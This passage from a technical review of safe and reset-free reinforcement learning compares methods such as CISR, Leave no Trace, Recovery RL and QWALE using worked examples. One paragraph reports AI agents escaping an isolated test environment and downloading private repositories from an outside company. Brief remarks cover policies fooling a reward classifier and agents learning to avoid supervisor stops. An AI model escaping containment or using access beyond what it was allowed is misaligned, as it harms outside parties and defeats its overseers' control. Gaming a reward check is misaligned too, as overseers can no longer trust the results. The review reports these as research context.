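| Noisy sensors | Optimised curriculum | 86.7% | 10.5% | 2.95 |
| | Narrow funnel | 65.1% | 32.4% | 1.2 |
| | Wide funnel | 75.1% | 14.0% | 4.05 |
| | No intervention | 85.5% | 11.8% | 1,651.9 |
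| Smaller network | Optimised curriculum | 92.2% | 6.6% | 2.2 |
| | Narrow funnel | 83.3% | 15.9% | 1.3 |
| | Wide funnel | 67.4% | 17.6% | 4.0 |
| | No intervention | 92.4% | 6.1% | 1,368.1 |

The remaining attempts ran out of time. The two rates for standard students in the narrow funnel add up to more than 100%, so at least one must be wrong. Over three repeats of the experiment, the same condition averaged 72.7% successes and 23.4% crashes.

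The narrow funnel keeps the craft above the pad, so a beginner soon learns to land there. But the beginner sees little of the rest of the map, so it has no experience to draw on when it drifts off course without protection. The wide funnel is closer to the original task, but a beginner can drift over the rough ground, repeatedly rescued, until time runs out. Standard students did better with the wide funnel, and students with the smaller network did better with the narrow one. For every kind of student, switching from narrow to wide worked better than using either alone.

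On the frozen lake, students trained with the optimised curriculum did better than students trained without a teacher. On the lunar lander, the two groups did about equally well, and the curriculum's main benefit was that training failures fell by a factor of 560 to 770.

### Why some craft still crashed

Some training failures remained because the interventions do not completely surround the danger. The wide funnel's formula leaves at least one gap. Its line is only 0.4 units high at the edge of the map, so a craft can fly off the side above that height without entering a trigger state. The narrow funnel's line is 16 units high there, which closes the gap, and students in the narrow funnel had fewer failures. Neither intervention checks the craft's sideways speed or spin over the pad, which may explain some of the other failures.

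After training, standard students from the optimised curriculum failed about 10% of their landings, but students trained without a teacher also failed 7.9% of theirs. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from the difficulty of the task and the limits of the student's learning method. Students with the smaller network failed less often, both with and without a teacher.

Proposition 1 would have guaranteed a low failure rate if the students had met a strict limit on rescues. It also implies that a student's rescues and failures per landing under the teacher, combined, must be at least as high as its failures per landing without the teacher. The standard students' failure rate in the final test therefore suggests that they still needed at least one rescue in about every ten landings when their training ended. This figure is rough because the final test had a longer time limit than the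 training.

The curriculum did not make the students safer once they were alone. Over the three repeats, standard students from the optimised curriculum crashed in 9.5% of landings, compared with 7.3% for students without a teacher. The other two kinds of student also crashed slightly more often after the curriculum, but these differences were small relative to the variation between repeats.

### The failures outside the training count

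The drop from about 1,229 failures to 1.6 covers only training. Turchetta and colleagues report failures in the final test separately, as a percentage. A trained craft needs 150 to 250 steps to land, so the test of 200,000 steps allows roughly 800 to 1,300 landings. If each student flew for the full 200,000 steps, a standard student from the optimised curriculum failed once or twice in training and then about a hundred times in the test.

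For the lake, the paper reports success rates but no count of unprotected falls. To plot the students' progress, Turchetta and colleagues also tested them on the unprotected lake after each of the 11 units. Each test lasted 10,000 steps, so the students spent as many steps on the unprotected lake as in training. The researchers say these tests were only for analysis and that nobody should run them in practice.

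As a reviewer pointed out, the results leave out the students that the teacher used for tuning. On the lake there were 30 of them, and the interventions kept them from falling during training. The 140 tuning students for the lander had no such guarantee. At the failure rates of the narrow and wide funnels, they would have failed between 140 and 480 times in total during training. A single student without a teacher failed 1,229 times, so for somebody who wants just one trained lander, the teacher reduces failures by a factor of three to nine instead of several hundred.

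The final tests could reverse even that result, because CISR scores every tuning student on landings made without protection. If each student makes 100 test landings and one in ten fails, the tests add 1,400 failures. Tuning in a simulator would avoid real failures, and reusing one curriculum for many students would reduce the number of tuning failures per student. The results for noisy sensors and smaller networks support reuse, though all the students flew the same craft to the same pad.

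Another reviewer thought such controllers would be very hard to build by hand without "intimate knowledge of the task". The funnels support this objection, because they lead to the pad and the limits on speed and tilt describe a gentle landing. They give the student information that it would otherwise have to discover by crashing.

The reviewers also wanted comparisons with other safe learning methods, and tests on real machines or harder tasks such as driving. The final paper has only the two simulations. Its claim to improve safety "by three orders of magnitude over existing approaches" rests on a comparison with students that used the same learning method without a teacher. That comparison doesn't show how CISR performs against other methods designed for safety.

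### Students that learn only to avoid rescue

A CISR student has to earn a reward while keeping its rescues within a limit. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied what a student learns when its only goal is to avoid the supervisor's interventions. The supervisor can end an attempt with an emergency stop, which gives the student a reward of −1. The student otherwise receives 0, and it never receives the task reward. In most of the experiments, the supervisor is an already trained expert program that stops the student when the student's chosen action is worse than the expert's by more than a set margin.

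φ(*s*, *a*) is the probability of a stop when the student takes action *a* in state *s*. The student tries to minimise the average of φ over the states it visits and the actions it takes. How much it learns from this depends on which actions the supervisor stops. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the expert's, the student can avoid all stops only by behaving like the expert. If the supervisor stops a single bad action in a single state, a huge number of policies avoid that action, and most of them may be useless.

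Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated this with a version of the lunar lander. In one experiment, the supervisor stopped any craft that descended too fast near the ground. CISR's interventions apply a similar test over the pad. Students that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground.

The paper's own method, RIFT, starts from a *prior policy* π₀, which the student has learned by imitating demonstrations. It looks for the policy π that does the following:

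maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( −φ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − ω KL(π(*s*ₜ) ‖ π₀(*s*ₜ)) ) ]

The KL term measures how far the student's action probabilities have moved from those of the prior policy, ω sets its weight, and γ reduces the weight of later steps. The student can avoid a stop in many ways, and with this term it tends to choose one that resembles the demonstrations.

In tests without the supervisor, students trained with RIFT landed successfully 99% of the time, compared with 62% for students that had learned only to avoid stops. When every stop in training came 32 steps late, RIFT's success rate was still 99%, while the other method's fell to 1%. When the supervisor missed nearly all the stops it should have made, the rates were 95% for RIFT and 20% for the other method. False alarms hurt RIFT more because they cut attempts short, so the student saw less of what comes later. When 99% of otherwise good attempts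 ended in a false alarm, RIFT's success rate dropped to 61%, about the same as the other method's 59%.

These rates are not comparable with CISR's 88%, because RIFT's students began with a policy copied from an expert and flew a version of the craft with finer engine control. But the hovering craft resemble the robot that satisfies Proposition 1 by never leaving its starting cell. CISR relies on its reward to prevent this, deducting 100 points if a craft hovers until time runs out.

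Avoiding stops also protects a student only from the dangers the supervisor monitors. In another experiment, the supervisor reacted only to the craft's horizontal movement, and the RIFT students that failed all crashed into the ground.

Pronovost and colleagues found that if the learning program treats a stop as the true end of an episode, the student learns to avoid stops above all else, even when they carry no penalty, and its success rate falls sharply. Their program therefore estimates the reward the student could still have earned and learns from the interrupted attempt as if it had continued.

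All of these experiments used simulated supervisors, and a person would probably be less consistent.

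## Learning the reset controller instead of being given one

Somebody has to build CISR's library by hand before training can start. In *Leave no Trace*, the agent learns its own reset controller to undo the task while it learns to do the task, and the controller can use only the actions that the agent already has. Eysenbach and colleagues reason that a sequence of actions is safe if the agent can get back to where it started.

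### Two policies that take turns

The agent has a *forward policy*, which earns the usual reward for doing the task, and a *reset policy*, which earns a reward for reaching states like those in which the agent normally starts. In the room with the stairwell, the forward policy would drive the robot to the door and the reset policy would drive it back to a2. For a walking robot, the reset reward is high when the robot stands upright. The policies take turns, so a trip back follows each crossing and the next crossing can begin without human help. Both policies can learn from the same recorded steps, so the reset policy can also learn about the room from a crossing.

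The reset policy also decides which actions the forward policy may take. If its value function rates a proposed action too low, the program discards the action and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an *early abort*. The permitted transitions are:

ℰ* = { (*s*, *a*) ∈ ℰ : *Q*ᵣₑₛₑₜ(*s*, *a*) > *Q*ₘᵢₙ }

Here ℰ is the set of all transitions, each written as a state and an action. *Q*ᵣₑₛₑₜ(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward of the reset policy after action *a* in state *s*, and *Q*ₘᵢₙ is a threshold that the experimenter sets. If the reset reward is 1 for returning and 0 otherwise, *Q*ᵣₑₛₑₜ is the probability of returning. A threshold of 0.7 then permits only actions from which the robot will return more than 70% of the time.

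In CISR, the designer chooses fixed trigger states, whereas ℰ* changes during training. As the reset policy learns to return from more states, the program permits more actions and the agent can explore further.

The method assumes that the agent can get back from at least one of the states that complete the task. If the task were to go through a room's only door, and that door locked behind the robot, the reset policy would learn to block the final move and the robot would never finish.

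When the reset policy fails to bring the agent back, the agent may be in a state that no policy could leave, or the reset policy may need more practice. The program can't distinguish these cases, so it requests a manual reset only after the reset policy has failed *N* times in a row. A larger *N* reduces the number of manual resets, but an agent that really is stuck spends longer without learning anything.

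### Three actions and three value functions

A neural network's estimates can be far off for states that were not in its training data. The program therefore trains an *ensemble*, a group of value functions that start from different random settings. Their estimates tend to agree where the agent has plenty of experience and to differ elsewhere.

Suppose the robot is in c1, directly above the stairwell on the grid. The ensemble has three networks, the threshold is 0.7, and the networks estimate the probability of getting back to a2 as follows:

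| Proposed action | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to b1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Right to d1 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Down into the stairwell | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

Eysenbach and colleagues propose three rules for combining the estimates. The optimistic rule blocks an action only if every estimate is below the threshold. It would let the robot drive into the stairwell, because network 1 has not yet learned what happens there. The realist rule compares the mean estimate with the threshold, so it blocks the move into the stairwell and allows the other two moves. The pessimistic rule blocks an action if any estimate is below the threshold. It allows only the move to b1, so the robot cannot continue toward the door until network 3's estimate for d1 rises.

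In a small grid world, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently. With higher thresholds, the other two never solved the task, much as CISR's students on the frozen lake never reached the goal when each reset sent them back to the start. In larger simulations, the choice of rule made little difference, but using an ensemble helped. On a task where an arm pushes a puck, an agent with a single network failed to learn and still needed many manual resets. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, slightly reduced the number of resets.

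### What the simulations showed

Eysenbach and colleagues used five larger simulated tasks. Two of them, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg in a hole, are fully reversible. The other three are not. In one, an arm can knock a puck out of reach. In the other two, a cheetah and a walker learn to run and walk on cliffs, and if they jump off, they stay at the bottom until they get a manual reset.

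On the ball-in-cup task, the agent with a reset policy returned the ball to its hanging position after each attempt and learned to catch it from below without any manual resets. The agent with only a forward policy failed to learn the task.

For the peg, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the reset policy inserts it and the forward policy pulls it out. Training starts with the peg in the hole. At first, early aborts happen when the peg has hardly moved, so the reset policy only has to push it back a short way. As the reset policy improves, the aborts happen with the peg further from the hole, and inserting it gets harder. This is a curriculum, as in CISR, but no teacher has to choose it. The agent learned to insert the peg, and after about a million steps it no longer needed manual resets. An agent that practised only insertion, with a manual reset to take the peg out after every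 episode, never improved.

On the other tasks, the researchers compared their method with the standard one, in which the agent gets a manual reset after every episode. With the puck, their agent learned somewhat more slowly but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. The cheetah needed about a tenth as many as with the standard method and ended with a much higher reward, possibly because it wasted less time at the foot of the cliff. The walker's results appear only as graphs in the appendix.

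Part of this saving has nothing to do with danger. The standard method resets the puck after every episode, even when nothing went wrong, so a reset policy that only returned the puck to its start would also reduce the number of manual resets. Changing the threshold is a better test of the early aborts. Values in these tasks run from 0 to 100. With the puck, raising the threshold to 80 cut manual resets by 33% and left the reward almost unchanged. With the cheetah, a threshold of 10 avoided 69% of the manual resets the standard method would have needed. (The paper says 69% of "early aborts", but the standard method has none, so it presumably means manual resets.) In the small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 avoided 78% of manual resets, and the agent solved the task in about the same number of steps.

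Letting the agent try more than one reset before asking for help also reduced manual resets. With the puck, an agent that asked for help after one failed reset used 64% fewer manual resets than the standard method. Allowing four attempts reduced the number by a further factor of 2.5, to about 14% of the standard figure, but lowered the reward by up to a quarter. With the cheetah, extra attempts cut manual resets to nearly zero without changing the reward.

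These figures are medians over five runs, excluding any run that failed to solve the task. The researchers say that in most experiments no runs failed.

### The first fall

Early aborts cannot prevent every accident, because an untrained reset policy hasn't learned which states are dangerous. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to enter a dangerous state, or one like it, and need a manual reset before it can learn to avoid such states.

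Suppose the robot's value functions begin by rating every action highly. The robot drives from c1 into the stairwell, the reset policy fails to get it out, and somebody carries it back up. The rating for that move then drops, but the ratings for entering the stairwell from the other three sides may not. A program that stores every rating separately would need four falls, one from each side. A neural network may lower the other ratings after the first fall, but this isn't guaranteed. A CISR student can train without any falls because the designer has already drawn a ring around the stairwell.

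The learned reset policy is also weaker than a winch, because it can use only the robot's own motors. But it can still be used outside the laboratory, where CISR assumes that its controllers are unavailable.

Another limitation Eysenbach and colleagues mention is that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad. A robot that breaks a wine glass does more harm than one that pushes a block out of reach, but both count as one reset. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty.

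### Forward and backward controllers on a robot arm

In a simulator, the program can measure exactly how far the agent is from its starting state. A real robot has to judge from noisy sensors whether it has restored the scene, and Eysenbach and colleagues expected this to make their method harder to move to hardware.

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for reinforcement learning on physical robots, uses cameras and a trained classifier for this. In one of its tasks, a forward policy trains a Franka Panda arm to move an object from the right bin to the left bin, and a backward policy returns it. For each direction, a classifier estimates from the camera images the probability *p* that the object has arrived, and the reward is log *p*. The reward is therefore −0.11 when *p* is 90% and −4.6 when *p* is 1%.

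A policy that maximises such a reward may find a position that fools the classifier without moving the object. The package therefore has an option to keep retraining the classifier, using the states the policy visits as examples of failure.

After 105 minutes of training both policies, the arm succeeded in all 100 test trials, 1.7 times the success rate of a policy trained only to imitate 100 expert demonstrations.

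Relocation was the only one of SERL's three main tasks that used a backward policy. In the others, fitting a connector into a circuit board and routing a cable into a clip, the arm only had to move to a new starting position. Relocation is also a favourable case, because returning the object is nearly the same task in reverse. Luo and colleagues say that learning without manual resets is still an open problem and that their two controllers might not suit every setting. They describe no early aborts, so the backward policy restores the scene but doesn't stop the forward policy from doing damage.

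### When to turn round

An agent with two controllers needs a rule for when to switch between them. Most methods switch after a fixed time or when the agent reaches its goal. Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, let the agent learn when to switch. They argue that an agent learns little from practising where it is already competent, so it should switch controllers once it is confident of reaching its goal.

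Their program, RISC, estimates the agent's competence as *F* = γⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps that the current policy needs to reach its goal. The probability of switching at each step is:

P(switch) = *F* × (1 − βᵏ)

Here *k* is the number of steps since the last switch, and β delays switching. If γ is 0.99, β is 0.9 and *k* is 20, the agent switches with a probability of 79% when it is 10 steps from the goal and 12% when it is 200 steps away. A minimum length for each trip keeps the agent from going back and forth in one small area.

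In *Leave no Trace*, an early abort turns the agent back when it may not be able to return. RISC does almost the reverse, turning the agent back when it has already learned how to reach the goal from there.

Patil and colleagues also changed how the learning program values the last state before a switch. RISC estimates the reward the same controller would have earned by carrying on. If the program treated the switch as the end of the task, with no more reward to come, it would value a state less simply because the other controller often takes over there. Pronovost and colleagues made a similar correction for emergency stops.

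On a benchmark of four simulated robot tasks, RISC scored best overall among the methods that learn without frequent resets. On closing a door and inserting a peg, it matched or beat an agent that received frequent automatic resets. Performance fell considerably without the new way of valuing the last state, and modestly without the learned switching. Patil and colleagues did not test RISC on a physical robot. None of their tasks contained irreversible states, and they warn that the method explores more aggressively and could get stuck where such states exist.

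### A car that learns by crashing

Robots that reset themselves have since appeared in laboratory work on tasks including walking, inserting cables and handling objects with robotic fingers. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around an indoor track, with no human help after training started. When the car hits a wall, a reset policy takes over and frees it. The forward policy resumes once the car has gone a set number of steps without touching anything.

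The fastest line around the track passes close to the walls, so the car's speed depends on how much its learning program penalizes collisions. Most earlier methods end the episode at a collision, as if the car could earn no reward afterwards. Honda and colleagues call this loss of future reward a "hidden collision penalty" because it adds to the penalty already in the reward.

Suppose the car will earn 50 points once it is driving again, and each step of delay reduces future reward by 1%. At 20 steps per second, a three-second recovery reduces the 50 points to about 27, a loss of about 23, but the usual method deducts all 50. A one-second recovery loses only about 9 points and the usual method still deducts 50, so the error grows as the reset policy gets faster. ReBound deducts only the points lost to the delay, plus the penalty that the designers put in the reward. RISC's approach would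 ignore the delay altogether, which Honda and colleagues say makes learning unstable in fast driving.

The ReBound paper reports that the real car learned to drive faster than it did with existing methods, whether or not those methods used manual resets. This was partly because its learning program penalized collisions less. That is reasonable for a small car on a track lined with hoses, but the same program would be a poor choice for a robot beside a stairwell. ReBound saves people from having to reset the car, but it is not designed to prevent collisions.

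The car also uses a fixed reset controller supplied by engineers, not a learned one. The controller plans with a model of the car, which works because a car at low speed is easy to model. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes another way to get a reset routine without trial and error, in which coding agents (AI programs that write software) produce it from a description of the task. In one example, a robot practises fitting a graphics card into a computer's motherboard. The reset routine locates the motherboard and the slot with cameras, grips the card, checks the grip by measuring torque, pulls the card out and carries it to a parking position. It detects when a step fails and tries again.

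Both of these 2026 systems again give the learning agent its reset controller. The robot doesn't have to spend time learning to undo its work, but this approach depends on a good model of the machine or on software that reliably recognises the objects.

### Returning to safety instead of the start

If a robot comes too close to the stairwell when it has nearly reached the door, it gains little by going all the way back to a2. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) argues that requiring a full reset can be impractical or inefficient. Its agent has a *task policy* and a *recovery policy*, and the recovery policy only has to bring the agent to a nearby safe state.

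A value function called a *safety critic* estimates the danger of each proposed action:

*Q*ᵣᵢₛₖ(*s*, *a*) = E[ Σ γᵣᵢₛₖᵗ *c*ₜ ]

The sum runs over the steps from the present onward, and *c*ₜ is 1 if the agent violates a constraint at step *t* and 0 otherwise. The discount γᵣᵢₛₖ makes distant violations count for less. If γᵣᵢₛₖ is 0.8, the value is 0.51 when a fall is certain to happen in three steps and 0.21 when it is certain to happen in seven. The recovery policy takes over when the value exceeds a threshold ε, so if ε is 0.3, it would take over in the first case but not the second.

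Suppose the room has a low step that the robot can roll down but cannot climb. Once the reset policy in *Leave no Trace* has learned this, it prevents the robot from rolling down because the robot could not get back to its starting place. The safety critic in Recovery RL allows the move because the robot comes to no harm, but somebody then has to carry the robot back up for the next attempt. Recovery RL needs the environment to be reset after each episode, which ends when the agent completes the task or violates a constraint.

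The recovery policy creates a problem for learning, since it can replace the action the task policy proposes with a different one. If the task policy proposes driving into the stairwell and the recovery policy moves the robot left instead, the program records the result as though the proposed action had caused it. This relabelling lets the task policy learn that proposing the stairwell gets the robot no closer to the door. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

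To reduce accidents during training, *Recovery RL* first trains the safety critic and the recovery policy on examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, these examples came from placing the agent in various positions and steering it toward the nearest obstacle. The agent still learns about danger from violations, as in *Leave no Trace*, but many of them happen under supervision before it starts the task. In a task where a robot must extract one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, although the main experiments used 20,000. Performance was much worse without these examples.

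The researchers compared methods by dividing the number of successes by the number of violations, after adding 1 to both. A method with 90 successes scores about 3 if it has 29 violations and about 9 if it has 9. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. It also scored three times as high as the next best method on the arm of a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. The robot test had three runs per method and only two competitors, one of which ignored the constraint.

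In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The safety critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not get the agent out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that in such cases the safety critic could call a human supervisor instead.

A recovery policy can also stop an agent from making progress. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a safety critic and a recovery policy before the agent learns its task. When an obstacle stood between a simulated robot and its target, the robot could get stuck at the edge of the danger zone, with the task policy driving it forward and the recovery policy driving it back. This sometimes continued even after training. They reduced the problem, and significantly reduced the number of violations, by giving the task policy an extra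 reward in dangerous states for choosing an action close to the recovery policy's choice. Their safety critic learns from an agent that explores at random, so the safety training is unsafe wherever collisions do damage.

*RESETTLE* (2026) adds a recovery module to trained robot policies. On a Franka arm, the module intervenes when a warning signal twice in a row exceeds a threshold calculated from the training data. With the module, two policies pressed a button in all 20 trials and put a carrot in a pot in 19 of 20. The true success rate is still somewhat uncertain, because a robot that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed in at least 19 of 20 trials about 7% of the time.

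### What people and equipment still supply

Much of the safety on these physical robots comes from the set-up around them. The car drives on a closed loop that it cannot leave. Honda and colleagues say their reset controller is reliable as long as collisions damage neither the car nor the track. Luo and colleagues' arm works with two bins, each 20 by 30 centimetres. If the arm dropped the object on the floor, the backward policy would not have practised retrieving it, and a person would probably have to pick it up.

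The arm also has a separate controller that limits how hard it can push. The learned policy chooses a target position ten times a second, and the controller pulls the arm toward it like a spring, adjusting the force a thousand times a second. If the spring had a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and the policy chose a target 10 centimetres below a tabletop, the arm would press on the table with 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms. The controller prevents this by moving the target closer to the arm's position. If it allows a gap of only 5 millimetres, the spring force is at most 10 newtons. In free space the arm can still travel a long way, because the permitted target moves with it.

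People also supply information that the robot would otherwise have to learn from its own mistakes. Luo and colleagues steered their robot arm through 20 demonstrations for each task, and a classifier needs examples of success. Thananjeyan and colleagues had to arrange the violations that their safety critic learned from. ENPIRE's coding agents need a task description, depth cameras, and existing software for recognising objects and planning movements.

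None of these reset controllers can repair a robot. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a carton of milk while learning to take it out of a fridge. The robot cannot continue learning until somebody wipes up the milk and puts the carton back.

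## Why the library cannot be used when the agent must not restart

In some tasks, nobody can restore the starting conditions, or restoring them would defeat the purpose of the task. An agent may be unable to restart for four reasons, and each one disables a different part of CISR's library.

### Four reasons not to restart

*The rescuing equipment may exist only in the laboratory.* CISR assumes this, and Proposition 1 bounds how often a trained student falls once the equipment is gone. But the proposition compares the same environment with and without the intervention. If the robot moves from its practice room to a building with a different staircase, the original probabilities *P* no longer describe its surroundings, and needing few rescues in the old room does not guarantee that it will rarely fall in the new building. The robot has to go on learning there, and although it may still recognise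 its trigger states, it has no winch to carry out the reset.

*There may be no path back from the agent's present state.* *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm learning to stack three blocks that knocks one off the table. A motor can return the arm to its starting position, but the block stays on the floor. The reset distribution fails here because it includes a state that no available mechanism can produce. The same problem arises when a reset covers only part of what the agent has changed.

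*OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes how AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). These events suggest, although neither source states it, that restoring the test environment to its initial state would not have undone the effects outside it.

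Returning the agent to its start may ruin its only attempt. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that has to fetch something valuable from a burning building. A tether could drag the robot back to the entrance, but the fire would have spread in the meantime. CISR's reset to start assumes that returning the robot also restores the building, which is true only in a simulator that restores everything at once. The teacher also cannot improve its curriculum policy, because it does so by comparing successive students and this mission happens only once.

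Stopping may be dangerous. A reset distribution must contain only safe states, and an aircraft at a standstill in mid-air is not safe. CISR's lunar lander can stop in mid-air during a reset because the simulator can overwrite its speed. A real aircraft cannot make a one-step reset either, since it cannot fly backwards to where it was a second ago. Equipment on the ground can have a milder form of this problem. In *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021) point out that resetting a live production system can cause costly disruption.

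### Fifty steps with and without a restart

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each step has a 2% chance of triggering a rescue. If the rescue returns the agent to the start, the agent always finishes in the end. It needs 50 steps in a row without a trigger, which has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, on each attempt. The average number of steps until it finishes, including those of the failed attempts, is:

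(1 / 0.98⁵⁰ − 1) / 0.02 ≈ 87

When the agent can restart after a trigger, it always succeeds but takes about 75% longer than a faultless run. If a trigger ends the mission instead, the same policy succeeds about 36% of the time.

An agent that must succeed in 95% of its missions without restarts can trigger a reset controller in only about 0.1% of its steps, a twentieth of the original rate. With restarts, the same reduction shortens the task from 87 steps to 51. This is a reason to measure rescues directly, as CISR does, and not just whether the student finishes.

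Longer tasks widen the gap. At a 2% risk per step, an agent has less than a 2% chance of completing a 200-step mission without a trigger. Returning to the start doesn't help much at this length either, because the agent then needs about 2,800 steps on average to finish.

These figures describe an agent that has stopped learning. While an agent is still learning, a restart can be useful even if nothing has gone wrong. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) restarted agents at random moments in small grid worlds. The restarts could speed up learning even where they did not help a randomly wandering agent find the goal sooner. In a task with a windy cliff, they sped up learning without changing which policy was best. An agent that must not restart therefore loses a way to learn faster as well as the library's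 protection.

### Learning within a single life

Chen and colleagues study what an agent can do when it has only one attempt. They call this setting *single-life reinforcement learning*. The agent has practised in a source environment and has kept its records. It then enters a target environment that differs in some way, such as a new starting position or new obstacles, and has to complete the task once. It gets no restarts and no human help, and the trial ends when it succeeds. The agent tries to maximise:

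*J* = Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ)

The sum runs over the steps of this one trial, so there is no average over episodes. The trial may have no time limit, but because of the discount γ, the agent gains by finishing quickly. The reward may come only at the end, so the agent can go a long time without any sign of whether it is making progress.

Chen and colleagues found that the obvious approach, continuing to train the agent's old policy and value function, often fails once the agent drifts into unfamiliar states. The value function has no data from these states and may overestimate some of them, which draws the agent further away. In ordinary training, a restart would soon end the drift. The researchers suspect that the usual algorithms are poor at recovering because restarts have always made recovery unnecessary.

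Their own algorithm, *Q-weighted adversarial learning* (QWALE), adds a reward for returning to familiar states that lie closer to the goal. It repeats these steps until the agent succeeds:

1. The agent acts and stores the state it reaches among its new records.
2. A classifier learns to distinguish states in the old records from states in the new ones. Each old state counts with a weight of exp(*Q* − *b*), where *Q* is its value on a scale from 0 to 1 and *b* is the value of the agent's most recent state.
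3. The agent receives the task reward plus −log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that its state comes from the old records.
4. A standard learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), updates the policy and the value function.

Suppose the agent's current state has a value of 0.4. An old state near the goal with a value of 0.9 then has a weight of 1.65, and one in a far corner with a value of 0.1 has a weight of 0.74. If each state is as common in the old records as in the new ones, an ideal classifier gives a *q* of 0.62 for the state near the goal and 0.43 for the corner, so the extra rewards are 0.97 and 0.55. A state that never occurs in the old records has a *q* of 0 and earns no extra reward. The agent therefore earns extra reward by returning to states in the old records, and earns more by then moving toward the goal.

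GAIL, an older imitation method, weights all old states equally, so both states would earn 0.69. That suits an agent that has an expert's records to copy. But QWALE's agent may have only records of its own mediocre practice, in which only some states are worth returning to.

### How often one attempt was enough

Chen and colleagues tested QWALE on four simulated tasks, with ten runs each. In the first, a gripper has to move a mug that starts in an unfamiliar place. In the second, a point has to travel 100 units to the right while an unfamiliar wind pushes it sideways. In the third, a running cheetah meets hurdles for the first time. In the fourth, a robot arm has to close both a microwave and a cabinet after practising each separately. A run counts as a failure if the agent has not finished after 200,000 steps.

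| Method | Mug | Wind | Hurdles | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWALE | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| GAIL, comparing states | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| GAIL, comparing states and actions | 7 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Continued training | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Continued training with a bonus for exploring | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Old policy with no further training | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Training from scratch | 8 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The numbers are successes out of ten. The old policy on its own did badly in every task, so practice beforehand did not replace learning on the spot. In the wind, the old experience even hurt an agent that simply continued training. That agent succeeded once, while an agent that started from scratch succeeded as often as QWALE but took about twice as many steps.

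Recovery from the wind can also be slow. The wind pushes the point sideways by about 0.85 units per step, and the point can push back by at most 1 unit. If it drifts for 100 steps, it needs more than 550 steps to return to its line. The median QWALE run in this task took only 1,700 steps, but two of the ten runs never finished.

QWALE had the lowest average number of steps in all four tasks, but ten runs are too few to measure its lead precisely. In the mug task, it averaged 44,400 steps, compared with 61,500 for the next best method. That difference is smaller than the standard error of either average. In the wind, its lead over continued training is much clearer.

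The single life in these experiments is also long: at ten steps per second, 200,000 steps would take more than five hours, longer than an agent would have in a burning building. Chen and colleagues also assume that the environment has no *sink states*, meaning states other than success that the agent can never leave. They modified the cheetah so that it could get back on its feet after flipping over. QWALE therefore handles an agent that nobody can restart, but not one that can get permanently stuck, for example by falling down a stairwell. It has no trigger states or limit on violations, and nothing prevents its agent from colliding with objects on the way back to familiar states.

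Chen and colleagues also tested MEDAL and Progressive Networks, two methods from related fields, on the mug task. MEDAL learns without restarts by training a second controller to bring the agent back for more practice. Progressive Networks was designed for learning many tasks in sequence. Each succeeded in three of ten runs. The researchers explain that such methods are meant to produce a policy that can do a task repeatedly. Going back to practise is useful for that, but it delays an agent that only has to succeed once.

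The paper lists other limits. No method succeeded in every run across the tasks, and all the main comparisons began with a policy and value function from earlier practice. The reward was also the same in practice and in the real attempt.

Later work has looked for guarantees in this setting. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023), for example, rewards an agent for spreading out through its environment. According to the paper, any such agent that can learn a task over many attempts can also learn it in one continuous attempt. The guarantee requires the agent to be *ergodic*, which means that over a long enough run, how often it visits each part of the environment does not depend on where it started. One long run then contains the same information as many short ones. A robot at the foot of the stairs is not ergodic, because it can never return to the rest of the room.

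Other researchers have adapted standard algorithms to work without restarting the agent when time runs out. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that agents learned all five of its additional simulated tasks with rare rewards without these restarts, although they sometimes performed worse. On a physical robot that had to pull up a ball using camera images, only one of the modifications the paper compared learned the task. Removing restarts can thus make a task harder to learn even if nothing in it is dangerous.

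### Training with resets that will later disappear

A designer may be able to offer restarts in training but not afterwards. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, models this case and begins by defining what makes a mistake permanent. The definition uses the *gain* of a state, which is the best long-run average reward an agent can earn from there. An environment is recoverable if the gain is the same everywhere:

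max *g**(*s*) − min *g**(*s*) = 0

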